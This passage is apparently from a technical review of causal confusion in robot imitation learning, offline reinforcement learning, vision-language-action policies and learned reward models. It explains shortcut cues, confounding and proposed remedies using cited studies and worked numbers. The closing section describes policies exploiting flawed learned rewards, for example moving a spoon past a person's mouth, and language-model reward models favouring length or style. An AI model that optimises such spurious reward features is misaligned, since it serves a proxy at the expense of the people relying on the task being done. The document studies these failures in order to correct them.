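Marking objects takes time that the teacher could spend on demonstrations. Dai and colleagues therefore gave ten people five minutes per method to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. The teachers gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. For equal teaching time, policies trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for policies trained without them. Eight of the ten teachers had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might do worse.

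Some of CIVIL's advantage in simulation may come from the extra images it trained on. In one task, the robot had to pick up a block that was always at the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL's extra images, which came with object positions but no actions, could show the block anywhere. Most of the other methods had no such images, so they may have failed because the middle of the table was new to them, whether or not they were following the wrong object.

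CIVIL depends on the teacher mentioning the right objects. If the teacher forgets one, the software may black out something essential, and mentioning an irrelevant object puts the spurious cue back. A teacher may well overlook things that experts do without thinking.

### When the records omit what the expert knew

All these methods assume that the learner's input contains the true cue. If the expert used information that is missing from the records, that information can confound the relationship between the action and the outcome.

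Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, but the records do not show which. Doctors can see the difference, and they give a strong treatment to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Everyone else gets a weak treatment. The table gives invented recovery rates.

| Treatment | Severe cases | Mild cases | Average in the records | If every patient received it |
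|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 50% | 95% | 54.5% | 72.5% |
| weak | 30% | 90% | 84% | 60% |

The strong treatment is better for both groups, but patients who received it do much worse in the records because most of them were severely ill. A Q-function trained on these records would learn values of 54.5% for the strong treatment and 84% for the weak one, and its policy would give everyone the weak treatment. A million more records would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. Resampling can't correct them either, because no recorded feature distinguishes the severe cases.

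In *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026) argue that many robot datasets have this problem. In a standard benchmark, the program that generated the demonstrations had the exact positions of the objects, but the learner gets blurry images in which the arm may block the view. The offline methods they examined were much less successful with images than with exact positions, in some cases by nearly 80%. Blurry images make a task harder even without confounding, so confounding may not explain the whole drop.

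The remedy starts from a worst-case lower bound on each treatment's recovery rate. Half of the patients received the strong treatment, and 54.5% of those recovered. The dataset doesn't include how the other half would have done on it. If none of them had recovered on it, the strong treatment's overall rate would be 0.5 × 54.5%, or about 27%. The same calculation gives 42% for the weak treatment. The true rates, 72.5% and 60%, are higher than these bounds.

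For decisions over many steps, the bound on the value of action x in state s is

μ(x) · [average recorded reward + γ · average bound on the next state's value] + (1 − μ(x)) · [worst reward + γ · worst bound over all states],

where μ(x) is how often the expert took action x in that state. A policy that maximizes the bound has a guaranteed minimum performance. It need not be the best policy. In the hospital it would still choose the weak treatment, because 42% is more than 27%. The records are consistent with a world where that is the right choice, and only new information, such as a trial or a record of severity, could settle the matter.

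The formula doesn't work directly for robots, whose actions are continuous, because the chance that the expert took exactly a given action is zero. Li and colleagues replace μ(x) with a classifier's estimate D of how much the action resembles the expert's. They also replace the worst case over all states with the lowest estimate among several Q-networks:

D · (average of the Q-networks) + (1 − D) · (lowest of the Q-networks).

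If two networks estimate an action's value as 6 and 4, the action gets 4.9 when it is typical of the expert (D = 0.9) and 4.1 when it is unusual (D = 0.1).

Adding the correction raised the method's average success rate across 25 image-based tasks from about 29% to 35%. The biggest gain was in moving a single cube, from 65% to 81%, though an ordinary offline method reached 82% on that task. Using more Q-networks generally made the results worse, possibly because the lowest of many estimates is too pessimistic.

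It isn't clear that this gain comes from handling confounding. Every Q-network learns from the same records by the usual Bellman update, although Li and colleagues describe the networks in slides for the 2026 ICML conference as different possible realities behind the same dataset. In the hospital example, all of them would learn a value near 54.5% for the strong treatment, so even the lowest would be well above the bound of 27%. The practical method does penalize unusual actions on which the networks disagree, but this is useful in offline learning with or without a hidden confounder.

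Li and colleagues also let their agents continue learning by acting. An agent cannot base its own actions on anything it doesn't observe, so its new experience has no such confounder. In two groups of tasks, returning to the ordinary objective at this stage worked better.

### Imitating an expert whose reasons are missing

Imitation learning has no rewards to bound. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider an expert who responds to a hidden condition that the learner can measure only with errors. One of their examples is a driver who senses how slippery the road is.

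Suppose the road is slippery 30% of the time, and drivers slow down when it is, so 80% of the recorded moments at low speed are on slippery roads. At low speed, drivers brake gently if the road is slippery and firmly if it isn't. A clone whose only input is speed learns to brake gently at low speed, because that matches 80% of the examples. If the clone controls a van with a speed limiter, low speed is no longer a sign of a slippery road, and gentle braking matches what the driver would do only 30% of the time.

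Bo and Ghassami want the learner to imitate a different quantity, the action the expert would choose most often if someone set the current state to s from outside:

P(action a if someone sets the state to s) = Σ P(u) · [1 if the expert takes a in state s under condition u, otherwise 0],

where the sum runs over the hidden conditions u. A clone would use P(u | s), the share of each condition among recorded moments in state s. With P(u), firm braking wins by 70% to 30%.

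The learner can't observe u, so it must estimate these quantities from the noisy measurements. If a sensor warns on 90% of slippery roads and 20% of others, and it warns 41% of the time overall, then 30% of the roads must be slippery, because 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, uses the previous observed state as a second source of information about the hidden condition, instead of taking the sensor's error rates as given. This works only if, once the hidden condition is fixed, the sensor's errors are unrelated to the observed states and the previous state influences the action only through the current state.

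In tests on partly simulated hospital records, CausIL performed better under distribution shift than cloned policies did. The CausIL paper also shows that the cloned policies' bias does not disappear with more data.

Imitating the causal target isn't always better. If drivers of the new vehicle still slow down on slippery roads, gentle braking at low speed matches the expert 80% of the time and firm braking only 20%. Bo and Ghassami accept that cloning is sensible when conditions don't change. Their target also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is, and braking firmly on ice is worse than braking gently on a dry road.

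### Why an imitator takes its own actions as evidence

A hidden confounder also misleads a policy about its own past actions, as with the siren that only the driver could hear. To see how the error builds up in a simpler case, suppose a person has been told which of two buttons is correct and presses it 90% of the time. A faint light also points to one of the buttons, and it is right only 70% of the time. A robot learns from recordings of the presses and the light, without hearing the instruction.

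At first the robot can only guess. Suppose it presses left, and the light then points right. In the recordings, a left press is nine times as likely when left is correct as when right is, while a light pointing right is only 3/7 as likely. A robot that predicts the person's next press as accurately as possible multiplies these ratios and gets odds of 27 to 7 in favour of left, or 79%. But the robot chose left at random, so its press is not evidence that left is correct. Based on the light alone, the probability that left is correct is 30%.

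The error grows with repetition because the robot counts each of its own left presses as further evidence that left is correct. After three left presses and three lights pointing right, it estimates a 98% chance that left is correct, when the estimate should be 7%.

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls such errors delusions and shows that a model avoids them if it treats its own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about the hidden context. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) calls the resulting behaviour latching. It proves that imitators that learn from their own attempts can recover from early mistakes in such problems, whereas those trained only on recordings of the expert treat their own past actions as if the expert had chosen them.

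Their experiments with a simple choice problem also had sharp thresholds between success and failure, and the button example has one too. If the person pressed the correct button only 60% of the time, a left press would be 1.5 times as likely when left is correct. Multiplying this by 3/7 gives 0.64, so each round would lower the odds of left and the robot would eventually switch. A less reliable expert would be easier to imitate because the expert's actions would reveal less of the hidden information.

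An imitator usually needs outside help to learn how to treat its own actions correctly. According to Bo and Ghassami, interactive methods that treat actions as interventions rely on expert feedback while the learner acts.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings can still teach a policy to gather the missing information itself. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents purely to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented to find out what affected what, then used the result to reach a goal. When the trained agents could act, they discovered and used causal links that never occurred in the training data.

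The agents had learned a procedure instead of a fixed answer. An expert that doesn't know which of several levers opens a door pulls each in turn and then uses the one that worked. A policy can learn this procedure from recordings in which the blue lever never opens the door, and it will still find the blue lever when that one works.

This result limits what we can conclude from the cup-and-bowl argument. Even if the recordings don't determine the right answer, they may contain a reliable way to find it. In a more complex environment with images, the agents also needed explanations in words during training. With these explanations, they could generalize correctly even from data in which the cues were perfectly correlated. Language models could also apply experimental strategies to new cases when prompted with a few examples of experiments that included explanations and reasoning.

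The method works only if the agent can experiment when it is in use, which rules out cases where a wrong action does serious harm. The recordings must also contain experiments. An expert that begins without the answer has no hidden knowledge that its actions could reveal, so a policy that imitates it is less likely to treat its own first guess as evidence. The maze expert, by contrast, sees the goal from the start and goes straight there, so its recordings contain no experiments to imitate.

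## Robot policies and reward models trained on large fixed datasets

Researchers now study causal confusion mostly in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots. A VLA model starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it on recorded demonstrations, mainly by behavioural cloning, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction should determine whether the robot reaches for the spoon or the can. But in many recordings, the camera angle or the objects on the table also reveal the task, and a policy can learn to rely on those cues instead.

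Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three robot policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot episodes, in which the spoon task and the Coke task come from two separately collected sub-datasets. The policies evidently associated some feature of the simulated scene with the Coke recordings, but Xing and colleagues do not identify the feature.

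### Why pooled recordings tie the view to the task

A laboratory usually records robot demonstrations in a few rooms, from a few camera positions and for a short list of tasks, so pooling data from many laboratories gives a large dataset made of narrow pieces. Xing and colleagues compared images from 27 OXE sub-datasets with ordinary image collections. They found that each sub-dataset had much less variety and that the sub-datasets overlapped very little with one another. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset whose collectors aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the ordinary collections by the researchers' measure.

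They then worked out how strongly this structure links the task to irrelevant features. Let u be a feature that matters, such as the instruction, and v one that doesn't, such as the camera view. Entropy, H, is the number of bits needed to specify a feature, and mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one feature reveals about the other. For two sub-datasets of equal size that share no views and no tasks, with view and task independent inside each, the normalized mutual information is

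2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂) adds up the entropies within the two sub-datasets.

The view shows which sub-dataset an episode belongs to and nothing else about the task, so I is 1 bit. Specifying the task takes that bit plus the average of H(u₁) and H(u₂), and specifying the view takes the same bit plus the average of the view's entropies in the two sub-datasets. The denominator is the sum of these two amounts, 2 + C/2, so the formula is 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

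If each sub-dataset has one view and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1.0, so the view determines the task. If each has two equally common views and two equally common tasks, all four entropies are 1 bit, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. The view then narrows four tasks to two, and the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

The formula can mislead, however. If each sub-dataset has four views and a single task, C is again 4 and the result is again 0.5, yet the view always identifies the task. Varying the views can only make the view harder to use as a cue, while varying the tasks forces a policy to read the instruction.

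Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the link more directly. If both laboratories keep their single camera views but also record a third task, which makes up half of each sub-dataset, the normalized mutual information between view and task drops from 1.0 to 0.4, because half of the episodes now show a task recorded from both views.

Xing and colleagues suspect that the distance between sub-datasets also contributes to the confusion. In OXE, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. Networks tend to learn large, simple differences first, so a policy is likely to learn to rely on the camera view before the instruction.

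### Breaking the link in simulation and on a real robot

To test this account, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each sub-dataset had its own range of camera views and its own object positions. In the tests, they combined the camera views from one sub-dataset with the object positions from the other. They trained Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction, and two VLA models, MiniVLA and π0. The π0 model had already been trained on large robot datasets.

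The policies never succeeded on the swapped pairings when there was little variety within the sub-datasets and a wide gap between them. All three had some success when the variety increased or the gap narrowed, and they stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. Adding object positions did not help Diffusion Policy, which had no instruction to follow. More variety could also reduce success. MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero when the number of views rose from 2 to 10 because each task got its own view, which made every view a reliable cue for a task.

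In a test on a real arm, π0 was fine-tuned on two objects, each filmed with a different camera, and then instructed to act on each object using the other camera's view. The shortcut degree in the table is a human rating of how far the robot did the task paired with that view in training, rather than the one requested.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with views swapped |
|---|---|---|
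| two objects, one view each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| the same, plus a third object filmed from both views | 0 | 0.75 |
| the same, plus synthetic images from the other view | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The recordings of the third object never show either of the original two objects from the other camera, so they contain no direct counterexample to the rule "this view, this object". They do show that the same instruction can go with either view, which was enough in this case.

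The synthetic images come from a model that redraws a scene from a new camera position, so they require no new demonstrations. Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects between images, which lowered the shortcut degree on a real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. They did not measure task success in the simulated version of that test because accurately cutting objects out of images was too difficult. Nobody has shown that either kind of augmentation works on a dataset the size of OXE.

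Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train an encoder to produce the same code for a given moment of a recording even when they change the camera, background or lighting. The policy then learns to predict this code for the next few moments and uses the prediction to help choose its actions. In a swapped-view test like Xing and colleagues', an ordinary policy never succeeded and had a shortcut degree of 0.73, while the new policy succeeded 58% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 0.05. Part of this gain may come from the altered recordings, which the ordinary policy did not train on.

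### High scores without the instruction

A robot can do well on a benchmark without reading its instructions if the scene shows which task to do. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from RoboCasa. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

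On three of LIBERO's four suites, the model without instructions succeeded 86% to almost 100% of the time. On the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions. In that suite, the same bowls, stove and drawer are used in several tasks.

Lian and colleagues express the difference as a limit on how much an instruction ℓ can reveal about the action a once the policy has seen the image v:

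I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

When each scene comes with only one instruction, the right-hand side is zero and the policy can learn nothing from the words. When a scene has four equally common tasks, the instruction can provide up to 2 bits of information.

This experiment shows that the instructions were unnecessary, but not that a model trained with them ignores them. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (February 2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues came closer to testing that by changing the instructions given to models trained with them. First they left the instruction out. Then they wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO layouts, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background, and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the old one. The table gives percentages of trials.

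| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The instruction has almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT. The π0 results in the second row are harder to interpret. π0 lost most of its success when the instruction was removed, so the words clearly influence it, but it still performed the old task 45% of the time when given a new instruction.

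In the suite where the new targets were former background objects, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene, and average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. Lack of skill therefore can't fully explain the failures. For many of those tasks, the robots had the skill but were using it on the wrong object.

### When the instruction is the spurious cue

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) explains how a policy can depend on its instruction and still go wrong. The study tested six VLA models and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, the requested object swapped places with another. Five models almost always went to where the object had been in training, and π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes.

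The robot could have produced that result by following either the scene or the name of the object. A second test separated these explanations by keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the old target's place, which means they were following the scene. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 changed direction, but they went to where the newly requested object had been in the training recordings for that object, not to where it was in the test scene.

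These models treat the word "butter" as a location. The failure is nearly the same as the one in the maze, except that each object's name is tied to its own location. The spurious cue need not be visual, and a test that only checks whether the robot reacts to new instructions would miss this version of the problem.

π0.5 turned out to know more than its behaviour suggested. Its instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The part of the network that processes the image reads the object's name and marks where the object is, and the part that produces actions reads this marked image. The action part also reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often the robot reached a moved object, under a stricter rule that gave the intact model 29 successes in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route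 raised it to 64. The model was already locating the moved object and using its location, but the direct route usually outweighed it.

In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar link from words to movements. The model GR00T-N1.6 had to take one of two objects. It chose correctly every time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom". When the instruction said "red" or "blue" and the objects had changed places, it chose correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During training "red" was paired with a downward movement, and the robot kept moving down after the objects were swapped.

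The same paper uses the term "causal confusion" for a failure in a longer task. In every training episode, the robot packed one of two burgers and then the fries, so the fries always came next when one burger was left. When a test began with only one burger on the table, the models skipped it and went for the fries.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Xing and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of data. But Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the two-view LIBERO test with more models and found that models trained on the same data can behave very differently. With the views far apart, π0 and π0.5 did the task that matched the view in 99% and 100% of swapped trials, respectively. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, though it also had only 10% success at the right task. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model generally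 made it rely more on the view, and the effect was largest with PaliGemma, the model used in π0. The replacement with the best scores on general vision-language tests also led to frequent use of the view.

Pretraining on robot data also matters. In a second simulator, the background colour matched the task during training. When the colours were swapped in testing, SmolVLA never followed the background, but a version with the same vision-language model and no pretraining of its action component followed it in every trial.

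Gerigk and colleagues looked inside the models for the reason. They compared the internal state h that precedes an action in a swapped trial with the average states for the two training pairings. One of these, c_task, shares the trial's instruction and the other, c_cue, shares its view. The action margin is

(distance from h to c_task − distance from h to c_cue) / (distance from c_task to c_cue),

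so a positive value means that the model is preparing the action that belongs to the view. Across 21 combinations of model and view difference, this number closely tracked how often the robots went on to do the wrong task. Blocking parts of the network one layer at a time showed that the image pulled the state towards the wrong task in the early layers of every model they examined this way. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to pull it back. In π0 this correction was weak or absent.

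Zhang and colleagues trace a difference between π0 and π0.5 to their general robot training, before either model was trained on LIBERO demonstrations. Both models were built from PaliGemma, which shifts its attention to a named object when the object moves. After the general training, π0.5 still did this but π0 no longer did.

Susceptibility doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model. SmolVLA resisted the camera view in Gerigk and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and colleagues found that the released LIBERO version followed the scene. The two versions had different training data and faced different cues. The training data determine which spurious cues are available, and the pretrained model affects how readily the policy adopts each one. Standard benchmarks reveal little about either. According to *Unmasking the Illusion*, a model with no robot pretraining scored 97.4% on LIBERO, matching its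 two pretrained versions, but did worse than both on CALVIN, a test in an unfamiliar environment.

### Making the policy use the instruction

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copied actions. During training, an extra classifier tries to tell from the visual features alone which task the robot is doing. The whole system minimizes

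action loss + w · classifier loss,

but the gradient from the classifier changes sign before it reaches the visual part of the network. The classifier therefore gets better at naming the task while the visual part changes to make that harder. Afterwards, the developers discard the classifier.

The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but the cue remained in the finished policy's visual features, where new classifiers could still use it to identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues think the visual signal for the task keeps changing while the policy trains, so the policy comes to depend on the instruction, which stays the same. The table shows percentages before and after adding task scrubbing.

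| Test and model | Success, cue swapped | Followed the cue | Success, usual pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera view, SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| camera view, π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| camera view, π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| background colour, π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| background colour, π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
| real robot, cup colour and background, SmolVLA variant | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

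In the camera test with π0.5, task scrubbing worked in two of three training runs. In the third, the model still followed the view about 90% of the time. SmolVLA had no shortcut to remove but still improved, which shows that task scrubbing does more than remove shortcuts. All the tests involve just two tasks. The method also requires task labels, and the developers chose w by checking performance on swapped pairings, which requires knowing the spurious cue in advance.

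Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, favours actions that the instruction makes more likely than the image alone does. It aims to raise

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v).

Suppose 90% of the demonstrations in a scene reach for a bottle and 10% for a cup. A policy that becomes certain of the target after reading the instruction gains log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, in log-probability when the target is the bottle, and log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, when it is the cup. The method estimates this gain indirectly, from how well the model predicts the instruction given the image and some extra tokens. Those tokens depend only on the image, so strictly they can't add information about the instruction, and why the method works is less clear than the derivation suggests. It still raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 55.2% to 66.5% on simulated tasks unlike the training scenes. On a real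 robot with four vegetables to choose from, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model.

Other methods leave the trained policy alone and adjust its actions as it runs. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without).

If the robot would move 4 cm left without the instruction and 1 cm left with it, ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, a move of half a centimetre to the right. With a separate policy trained without language providing a_without, this method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it performed the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%.

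Exaggerating the influence of the instruction is a bad idea when the instruction itself is misleading. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this method, without the separate policy, on moved objects. Correct reaches for a can of alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the others ended at the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be. They instead strengthen the instruction's influence through the image and subtract its direct influence. This raised π0.5's success rate on moved objects in one LIBERO suite from 16.6% to 40.8%, but lowered it on the original tasks by 1.5 percentage points. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, which the model could not reliably find in the image.

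A few counterexamples can help as much as any of this. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and 0, 1 or 2 of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no alternative demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two. Adding their guidance method raised these to 8, 20 and 30. Two demonstrations per task is far fewer than the 200 varied-goal episodes in the maze, but π0.5 could already handle such objects and only had to learn that the scene allowed more than one task.

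### Reward models learned from preferences

So far the reward, where there was one, has been correct. Often nobody can write down a suitable reward, and developers learn one from people's choices instead. A person compares two recorded attempts, A and B, and a network learns a reward r that makes the choices likely under

P(B preferred) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

If r(B) is 3 and r(A) is 1, for example, the reward model predicts that the person will choose B 88% of the time. A policy is then trained to maximize r. If the preferred attempts share an irrelevant feature, the reward model can become causally confused and reward that feature. The policy will then pursue it even if the policy's own training works perfectly. This differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct.

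Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, so that d is 0 at the mouth and negative beyond it. A sensible reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the mouth, −d ranks positions the same way, but it keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth. The network learned something close to −d, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

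The preferences in these experiments came from a known true reward, so Tien and colleagues could compare policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons for each task.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
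| feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies did very well by the learned reward they trained on, so poor policy training can't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the good policy scored 124. By the true reward, they scored −27 and 129, respectively.

The held-out comparisons had the same gap as the training data, so they did not reveal the reward model's error. The error appeared when the policy was optimized for high scores from the reward model, which led it away from the recorded attempts. Offline Q-learning has the same problem with untried actions. In this case, however, the policy could act freely in a simulator and still could not correct the mistake, because its only reward came from the faulty reward model.

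In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The network's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which have no direct effect on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy but raised validation accuracy only slightly. Across the experiments, higher validation accuracy sometimes went with worse behaviour. Errors in the stated preferences and missing information about relevant features also made the problem worse.

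Better coverage would help, such as a few comparisons that include a spoon behind the head. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) use the model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask about. They also infer some answers by transitivity, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one. The person could be choosing by color or by size, but the sentence "because it picks up the large box" shows that the reason is size. Their method turns the sentence into a direction in the network's representation space, then splits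 the representation of each attempt into a part along that direction and a remainder. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), an attempt at (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). Training requires the first part alone to explain the choice, and one version also penalizes any difference between the remainders of the two attempts being compared.

This arithmetic doesn't stop the network from placing redness along the "large box" direction if the two always occur together. The method still outperformed its rivals when the colours changed, with up to 1.5 times their accuracy, and policies trained offline on its rewards performed up to twice as well on new tasks. Reusing a reason in several tasks may help, because the irrelevant features are less likely to be the same in all of them.

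Reward models for language models have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length and style among the features that can raise an answer's score without making it better, and tries to separate them from the features that should count. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial pairs of answers to the training data. Some pairs differ in a single quality that should matter, while others differ only in ways that shouldn't and are labeled as ties. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. Tien and colleagues' robot experiments are a reason for caution about such scores, since they showed that a reward model can predict nearly every held-out preference and still train a policy that fails.
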